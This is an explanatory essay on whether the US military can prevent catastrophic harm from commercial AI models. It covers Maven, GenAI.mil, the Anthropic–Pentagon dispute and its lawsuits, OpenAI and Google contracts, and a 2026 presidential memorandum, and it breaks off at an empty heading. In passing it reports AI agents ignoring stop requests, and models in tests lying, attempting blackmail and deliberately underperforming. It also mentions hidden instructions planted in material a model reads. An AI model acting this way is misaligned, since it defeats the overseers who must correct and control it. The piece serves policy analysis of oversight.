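# Can a Military Keep AI Companies' Models from Causing Catastrophic Harm in War?

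## The question and the means a military has to answer it

Military artificial intelligence used to mean software built for one job, such as picking out vehicles in drone footage. Since 2024 the US armed forces have also used private companies' general-purpose models, the kind the public uses to write emails and computer code, to sift intelligence, plan operations and rank targets. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) did not build these models, and their developers admit that the models make mistakes. Can a military keep them from causing catastrophic harm when humans make few or none of the decisions? Catastrophic harm here means mass death, unintended war between major powers, nuclear use, or lasting loss of control over an AI system.

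The question reached the general press over a few days in 2026. On Friday 27 February the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, the company that makes the model Claude, because Anthropic would not drop its ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hours later OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, signed a deal with the Pentagon. On Saturday the United States attacked Iran, and The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command was using Claude in the operation. By Monday 2 March New York Magazine had published an interview with Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer who studies military AI at Georgetown University, under the headline *Can the Military Prevent AI From Going Full Terminator?* (2026).

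Probasco thought the two sides were closer than they sounded. The Pentagon was promising not to use the models unlawfully, and Anthropic was asking that they not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. But she also saw a gap, explaining in the same interview that American law does not deal with autonomous weapons the way people tend to assume. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, states that US policy does not prohibit such weapons. So a promise to stay within the law does not rule out autonomous weapons, as Anthropic wanted to do.

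### How company models reach soldiers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Most of the ones the Pentagon buys are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and code and respond to ordinary sentences. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* describes their output as "convincing but not always correct". They can also run as agents, carrying out tasks of many steps by themselves and using other software along the way. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to DefenseScoop.

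Most personnel access these models through GenAI.mil, a website that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to its three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told them to use AI every day and said "it should be your teammate", according to Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. The site started with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok at the end of August 2026. It handles sensitive but unclassified material, and people typically use it for routine work such as travel forms, contracting paperwork and policy drafts. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reported that a Pentagon official, James Mazol, said 1.7 million people had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day. That same week Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in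 one week*, reported a higher figure from another official, so the totals are rough.

Classified networks matter more because most of the military's daily work happens there. Until 2026, Anthropic was the only company with a language model running on them. In May 2026, the War Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX (which has merged with xAI), to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Mazol said in September that frontier models would spread to the secret and top-secret networks and to special access programmes, which hold the most closely guarded projects.

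A model can also arrive inside another firm's product, which is how Claude came to be used in the war. Maven is the Pentagon's programme for finding and managing targets with AI. It began in 2017 by analysing drone footage. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took its place. Palantir builds the programme's software platform, the Maven Smart System. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described the platform to Al-Monitor (2026) as "essentially an overlay" on data the military already collects.

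*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen of CSIS, pieces together how the platform works from public demonstrations and Palantir's documents. The platform combines feeds from drones, satellites, radar and intercepted signals on one map. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models trained for this purpose mark possible targets with yellow boxes. When the user picks a target, the software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could hit it and ranks them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user chooses from these options, orders the strike and watches the result, all on the same screen.

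The language model works on top of this. An analyst can ask it questions in plain English, have it look for patterns across thousands of detections, or have it suggest possible courses of action. Claude served as that model from late 2024, when Palantir brought it onto classified networks.

The gain in speed is large. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An unnamed intelligence official told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models make it another five times faster. That is one anonymous estimate, but demand for Maven is clear. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September.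 *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October.

It is less clear who answers for the Maven Smart System. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm in November 2026 who directs it. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told Vincent that who runs such a programme "isn't a minor detail".

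### How much a human decides

In office work, a person makes every important decision. The model drafts a memo, somebody reads it, and a mistake usually wastes time or causes embarrassment. People have somewhat less control over agents, because nobody reads every step.

In decision support, by contrast, the software finds, ranks or recommends, and a human makes the decision. Maven is a system of this kind. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, insisted in March 2026 that humans always make the final decision to engage a target, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Even if that is true, the human may have only a small role, because the officer chooses from options that the machine drew up, in whatever time the pace of the war allows. The officer may also accept the machine's recommendation without checking it, a habit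 psychologists call automation bias. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, fears this habit will turn approval into "a mere formality".

When software controls a weapon or a cyber operation, a person sets the task and the limits beforehand, and the software then picks the targets or the next move. US officials have not publicly confirmed whether they have built such weapons. OpenAI explained in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that it keeps its models in the cloud and off "edge devices", meaning computers in the field such as those aboard a drone, because a model there could end up running an autonomous weapon.

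The line between recommending and controlling is blurry. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan describes a set-up in which the human's only contribution is to approve a target with one tap on a screen, and Palantir's software connects everything else, from the sensor to the weapon.

Militaries describe these arrangements by where the human stands in relation to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. The Congressional Research Service sets out the Pentagon's version:

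- With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. A missile that steers itself to a target someone chose still counts.
- With a human on the loop, the weapon can select and engage targets itself while an operator watches and can stop it.
- With the human out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. This is an autonomous weapon in the full sense.

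The labels do not indicate whether the person understands the machine. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq. Paul Scharre, who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, writes in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that humans were in the loop both times but did not understand what the automation was doing. A human in the loop therefore provides some protection, but how much depends on time, training and the quality of the information on the screen.

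### Three routes to catastrophe

Some experts expect catastrophe from military AI and others a run of ordinary failures, but the harm could come about in roughly three ways.

The most mundane catastrophic harm is a large number of wrong strikes made quickly. US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran campaign, or about 340 a day. If one in a hundred had been a mistake, there would have been about 130 wrong strikes in under six weeks. On the first day, a US missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. American intelligence maps did not show that the site, once part of a military base, was now a school. It is unclear whether AI played any part, and officials thought human error more likely, according to Klare. Either way, a faster targeting system can draw on the same outdated records, and it leaves people less time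 to notice the errors.

Escalation that no government intended is harder to illustrate, because it has not yet happened with AI. In an October 2025 interview with Rodriguez, Scharre described the risk of "flash wars", named after the flash crashes in which trading programs send a stock market plunging within minutes. Two rival states might both automate their responses because the slower side expects to lose. One system could then classify a movement as an attack and react, and the other would react to that. Each may be working as its designers intended, and neither military could have tested the two systems together, because neither will hand its software to the enemy. Stock exchanges can halt trading during a crash, but no one has the authority to pause escalation between two countries on the edge of war.

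A model may also act against its instructions. A safety researcher at Meta, for example, watched an AI agent delete her inbox while it ignored her requests to stop. Misalignment is the general term for a model's pursuit of something other than what its developers and users intend. In tests, models have lied, tried to blackmail users and deliberately underperformed, so CNAS treats such behaviour as "a new kind of insider threat" for a military. The same failure would be far more serious in an agent with access to weapons or to an enemy's power grid. A human's approval at the start would protect nobody, because the model would be departing from what the human approved.

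### The means of prevention

Past cases give some reason to think a military can prevent such harm. Stuxnet, a cyber weapon aimed at Iranian centrifuges, spread to computers in 150 countries but did no collateral damage, because its designers had built in safeguards. Russia's NotPetya worm of 2017 had no safeguards and caused $10 billion in damage far beyond Ukraine. Scharre, who draws the comparison, also argues that armed forces want reliable weapons out of self-interest. After the second Patriot shootdown, the US military effectively took the system offline for the rest of the invasion. That incentive is real and doesn't depend on anyone's ethics, but it works best on failures that people can see and survive. Stuxnet's designers also wrote its limits into the code, whereas a language model's behaviour comes from training.

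Six means of prevention are available, some in the company's hands and most in the government's.

1. The company's usage limits are its own terms forbidding certain uses, whoever the customer is. A company that runs the model on its own cloud can also back them with software that checks for violations.
2. Contract terms bind the government to what it has signed. The lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, adds little restraint of its own. It is as strict as the law behind it.
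3. Weapons rules are the military's internal policy. The main American one is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Certain weapons also need approval from top officials before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this in an urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons, which on its face leaves out software that only recommends targets.
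4. Test and evaluation is how the military establishes that a system works as intended in realistic conditions. The enemy complicates it, since an opponent can plant false data or hide instructions in material that the model will read. So does the pace of the industry. Directive 3000.09 demands new tests when a weapon's way of operating changes, and companies replace their models every few months. When ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil, its next version was already on the way.
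5. The commander's judgement is the check closest to the strike. It includes the choice to slow down, to ask for more intelligence or to leave the system switched off.
6. Law includes the law of war, which requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain, as well as whatever Congress enacts. On autonomous weapons Congress has so far asked mainly for information. The Pentagon must notify it of changes to Directive 3000.09 and of any waiver, and must report each year through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

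## Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

The break between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026 is the clearest evidence so far of how effective a company's usage limits are. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed both sides' emails, memos and sworn statements. Neither side disputes most of the facts she set out.

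### How the talks broke down

For about two years the limits caused little friction. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 signed the two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms were looser for the Pentagon than for the public. By January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare", which most news reports call fully autonomous weapons.

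In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every limit and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the clause compulsory in every Pentagon AI contract, in a memo with a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged drafts by email all winter. Lin found the emails consistently respectful.

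Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that no vendor would ever hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of sensitive government systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

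Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, called the designation unprecedented.

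The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." By then the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies were dropping Claude, and the agency responsible for US nuclear warheads had told its teams to pause work that used the model. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the government's measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they stood.

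### Reliability against authority

Anthropic defended its limits mainly on engineering grounds. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake would be. On surveillance, he thought the model might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance "that existing law was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. He presented the limits as based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its product fails, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

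Anthropic also made a moral argument, saying that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". This made the company an easier target, because a customer can accept or ignore a warning about reliability, while a limit based on the seller's values gives the seller a say in policy.

The Pentagon objected to Anthropic limiting how it could use Claude. Hegseth wrote that it must have Claude for "every LAWFUL purpose", and that the president and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Michael testified that in a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is right, an officer with minutes to decide could have had to wait for the company to answer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role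 in operations beyond the usage limits.

Thayer (2026) put the objection more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He is a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, and filed a brief on the government's side. He sees "operational uncertainty" whenever the vendor of a critical system "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". But he accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could buy elsewhere. So the disagreement is narrower than the insults of February suggest. It is about whether a company may sell to the military with conditions attached.

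The Pentagon's principle that elected officials should decide does not imply that Claude is fit to run a weapon. A person could agree with Hegseth on that principle and still expect such a weapon to fail for the reasons Amodei gave.

### The kill switch

To justify the designation, the government had to show a risk to its systems. Its whole case for that risk came from a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company felt that someone had crossed its red lines.

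His main reason for suspicion was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. But the company took no action to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to that use.

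Two Anthropic executives said under oath that once a model is in service on a national security system, the company cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. They said Anthropic first hands the model over to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test it with prompts that imitate real tasks, comparing its answers with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. By their account, the model does not change by itself once in service, and Anthropic cannot update it like ordinary software. The company has to train a whole new model, which goes through the same tests before it replaces the old one.

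The government offered no evidence against any of this testimony. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation, but he left that claim out of his next declaration a week later. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". The executives who testified have an obvious interest, but the Pentagon runs these systems and was well placed to contradict them, so the evidence indicates that there was no kill switch.

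The government fell back on a different fear, that Anthropic might secretly train the next version of Claude to malfunction or to follow the company's moral judgements. This is possible, since a company shapes a model by training it. Lin was unconvinced because the Pentagon tests every new version and decides whether to install it, and because the government cited no sign of tampering from its own audit. She also noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left only the claim that it could not trust Anthropic in particular. Even this claim seemed inconsistent with the government's behaviour, because in April officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos. News reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos.

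*Judge* (Huamani, 2026) reports that government lawyers argued at a hearing on 30 July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. I think the lawyers were largely right, but the problem extends far beyond Anthropic.

The argument that testing could miss a deliberate change helps the case against one vendor, but it also weakens the Pentagon's reliance on testing for all of them. The same tests could just as easily miss an unintended flaw, because sample prompts reveal only the behaviour they happen to trigger. In June 2026, the US required that no company be able to disable or change a fielded system without government approval, but this does not make the models easier to inspect.

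### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. Lin heard the case about the older law, section 3252, which dates from 2010. The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, requires challenges to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues. It blocked Trump's order to the agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under section 3252. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully changing suppliers. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit but did not ask for an emergency stay, and the two sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

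Lin's ruling of 27 August made most of this final. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, which she read to mean "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while negotiating with the company, and finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors' commercial dealings with Anthropic.

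The judge rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his powers, and she repeated that the Pentagon may choose its vendors and lawfully end its contracts. She did not decide whether Claude is too unreliable for autonomous weapons, or whether such weapons are lawful. Her ruling protects Anthropic's freedom to argue for usage limits, but it gives no company a right to have its limits accepted.

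The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports.

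On 25 September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read the 2018 law as covering the risk that "any person", hostile or not, may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The company's motives made no difference, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The absence of a kill switch made no difference either, because the Pentagon cannot use systems "trapped in amber" and will need new versions, Katsas wrote.

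The two courts agree more than the results suggest. The D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2010 law. But Lin concluded that the government was retaliating for Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that it acted because the company refused a contract term.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She took "manipulate" in the 2018 law to mean something deceptive, because the law lists it beside words like "sabotage". That would not include "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The majority's reading could apply to all the leading developers, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, had backed Anthropic in court, and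 its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticises the ruling for the uncertainty it creates for contractors.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

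For now the Pentagon's designation under the 2018 law stands, and it bars the military and its contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* reported that Michael said in early September that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". His statement was consistent with Lin's ruling, which did not cover this second designation. The ruling removed the first designation, Trump's order to the agencies and the wider ban on contractors. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government was expected to appeal.

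### What the limits could have prevented

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were purely contractual, and that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used the model. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. To find out about the Maduro operation, the company apparently had to ask a contractor. If a unit had connected Claude to an autonomous weapon on a classified network, Anthropic might have learned of it only from press reports, or not at all.

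A contract can still influence people even when nobody is watching them. Companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon, such as Palantir, had agreed to the same limits, so their lawyers would have had reason to object to a project that broke them. A programme manager who wanted Claude for a forbidden use would have had to ask for an exception or find another model. The Pentagon presumably expected the terms to have some effect, since it fought over them.

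Training goes further than a contract, because a model that has learned to refuse a task will refuse it on a classified network too. But training is imprecise. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude was refusing some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix this, and nobody alleged malice. A mistaken refusal in the middle of an air defence operation would be much harder to fix in time. The majority in Washington therefore had reason to worry about refusals, although "supply-chain risk" is an odd term for them.

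A bigger weakness is that the two limits covered few of the ways Claude could contribute to a catastrophe. Perfect compliance would have kept it out of weapons that choose their own targets, but Anthropic's terms still let an officer approve Maven's targets without checking them, because that is not autonomous warfare. The terms also allowed offensive cyber operations and did nothing to keep a commander from acting on bad advice in a crisis with another nuclear power.

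One company's refusal also does not bind its rivals. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI quickly stepped in. Such limits restrain the military only if the other leading companies insist on them too, or if one company's model is so much better that the Pentagon cannot do without it. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it riskier for any of these companies to insist on limits.

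There is still a good argument for such limits. The developer has usually seen more of a model's failures than any customer has, and its terms are one of the few restraints that the Pentagon cannot waive on its own. The argument against them is that nobody elected Amodei, and a company with different values could use the same leverage to push the military in a worse direction. Companies also give up limits under pressure, as Anthropic did with most of its own before it refused to go further.

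Military rules only partly replace Anthropic's restrictions. Directive 3000.09 replaces Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons with an approval process that the Pentagon wrote and can change. That process could work as well as the ban if reviewers examine reliability closely and are willing to withhold approval, but they do not have to accept the developer's opinion of its own model. The directive does not cover mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon has promised to obey existing law on surveillance, which Amodei had called out of date.

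## The contracts that replaced company limits

Once OpenAI, Google and others had accepted terms like those Anthropic refused, the main restraints on company models in classified work were the ones the Pentagon chose to write into its own purchases. Procurement, or government buying, can be a means of control. Before signing, a buyer can demand a level of performance, inspect how the seller built the product, run its own tests and refuse to buy. Afterwards it can keep testing and end the contract. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* points out that a buyer can influence how the seller designs a weapon, whereas a legal review decides whether the military may use it.

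The seller negotiates too, and the type of deal affects which side gets its way. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains the types in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). When the government buys a commercial product by the usual route, the seller's standard terms are the starting point, including any limits on use. The Pentagon's 2025 deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were "other transactions", a flexible arrangement for research and prototypes that falls outside the main federal purchasing rules. The two sides negotiate all the terms of such a deal, so it was not unusual for Anthropic to ask for limits. The same flexibility also means the government gets a right to audit or test only if its negotiators ask for one.

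### What the Pentagon asked for in January

In the strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Hegseth ordered officials to put the lawful-use clause into every AI contract within 180 days, by 8 July. The strategy also requires them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". That phrase covers more than contract terms, because a refusal trained into a model or a filter running on the company's servers also constrains use. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, reads it as aimed at both contractual and technical limits.

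Hegseth had his clause early from the suppliers that mattered most, the eight companies cleared for classified networks in May.

The strategy's other big demand was speed. Hegseth argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release and made this "a primary procurement criterion", so any testing and installation must fit into those 30 days. He also listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. On paper, that might include the testing rules in Directive 3000.09.

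Some of this can be defended. Newer models usually make fewer mistakes. The strategy also requires systems with interchangeable parts, so that a programme can replace one company's model with another's. A buyer who can switch in days has real power to refuse a model. The Pentagon lacked that power in February, when it gave itself six months to phase out Claude. But somebody first has to notice that a model is bad, and the 30-day target leaves less time for that.

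### OpenAI's terms and Google's

OpenAI published the main clauses of its agreement on 28 February and added wording on surveillance on 2 March. Google signed its classified agreement in late April. Outsiders know about it mainly through reporting by The Information, a technology news site. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* and 9to5Google both quote that reporting.

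| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | "all lawful purposes" | "any lawful government purpose" |
| Autonomous weapons | The model will not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | The model "should not be used for" them, target selection included, "without appropriate human oversight and control" |
| Veto | None in the published clauses, but OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke it | No right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" |
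| Where the model runs | In the cloud only, never on devices in the field | On classified networks, where the Pentagon's software connects to Gemini |
| Safeguards | OpenAI runs and updates its own, at its "full discretion" | Google helps to adjust its filters and safety settings when the government asks |
| Company staff | Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances | Not among the reported terms |

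OpenAI's contract is narrower than its public promise. The company lists "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" as a red line, but the contract forbids this only where law or policy requires human control. The policy, Directive 3000.09, does not ban such weapons. OpenAI answers that its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so loosening the directive would not loosen the contract. The published clause cites the directive's version of 25 January 2023, which Tillipman found suggestive but not conclusive, since the answer depends on wording that OpenAI did not publish.

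The company puts more weight on keeping its models in the cloud. This is a serious obstacle to using them in a drone that has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio, but a weaker one for a weapon that stays in contact with a data centre. It is no obstacle to cyber operations or target recommendations, because the models can produce both from the cloud.

OpenAI's filters, which it calls classifiers, could stop a forbidden use while it is happening, which no contract clause can do. Tillipman thinks they may be the most meaningful protection in the deal. But the Pentagon may use the model for all lawful purposes, and OpenAI has full discretion over filters that might block some of them. Which provision prevails, she points out, is unclear from the published clauses. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped that good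 models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one rival, presumably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. OpenAI therefore has leverage only while its models are better than those of more compliant companies.

Google gave up most of that leverage when it agreed to adjust its filters on request. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that the company was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). He said on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, Fortune (2026) reported. Google's wording is the stronger of the two in one respect, because it mentions target selection and so could apply to a system like Maven if officers stopped checking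 what the software proposed. But Google has no veto and would struggle to find out whether officers had stopped checking.

Google can still decline work before it starts. It pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported. Once the military is using a model, the company has few good options. Tillipman notes that the law on federal contract disputes does not cover agreements known as "other transactions", so a company working under one has only the remedies it negotiated. Ending the contract comes after the harm and may not stop the military from using the model. She cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had told commanders to stop using it.

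Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) argues that when the military signs up many companies at once, each is also less able to enforce its own policies. Companies have had more success when they objected together. In March the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, proposed a clause that would have stopped AI systems from refusing requests because of their makers' policies. It substantially rewrote the clause in June after heavy industry pushback, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

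### The memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June President Trump turned much of the Pentagon's position into policy for every national security agency. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has four pillars. Adoption means getting frontier models to national security staff "without delay". Adaptation means using commercial or open-source AI from many suppliers, and building it in-house only where those are inadequate. Assurance covers testing and control. Accountability means that commanders and agency heads are responsible for lawful use, and that agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance.

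The assurance pillar matters most for preventing catastrophe. Every AI system that the agencies adopt must have four properties:

- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions.
- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
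- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action.

These are better questions to ask about a weapon than whether its use is lawful. A model could pass every legal test and still fail on robustness the first time an enemy feeds it false data. But the definitions contain no numbers. No language model literally performs "without failure", so somebody has to decide how many failures are tolerable and under which conditions. The definition of controllability also doesn't specify who monitors and who takes corrective action.

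The same pillar contains the no-disable rule. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable or degrade a system that US forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* summarises this as a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system "without prior approval". The rule appears to conflict with OpenAI's "full discretion" over its filters, because a new filter can prevent a use that previously worked.

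Agencies must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. They can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. The law firm Crowell & Moring interpreted this rule as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). That is surely its main purpose, but the pillars also require reliable and controllable AI, so an agency could use the same power against a supplier whose models kept failing.

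Much depends on tests that did not yet exist. The memorandum gave the Pentagon (acting through the head of the National Security Agency) and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and validating AI. These were due on 3 October, along with a joint risk strategy and a training curriculum. A policy on governing AI in national security systems, a classified annex and the revision of Directive 3000.09 were due on 3 September. Agencies could miss several of these dates without the public finding out, because the annex is secret and the test methods go to two White House officials for review and are made public only "where appropriate". Nobody can sue to enforce any of the memorandum's requirements.

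### Assurance, or guardrails removed

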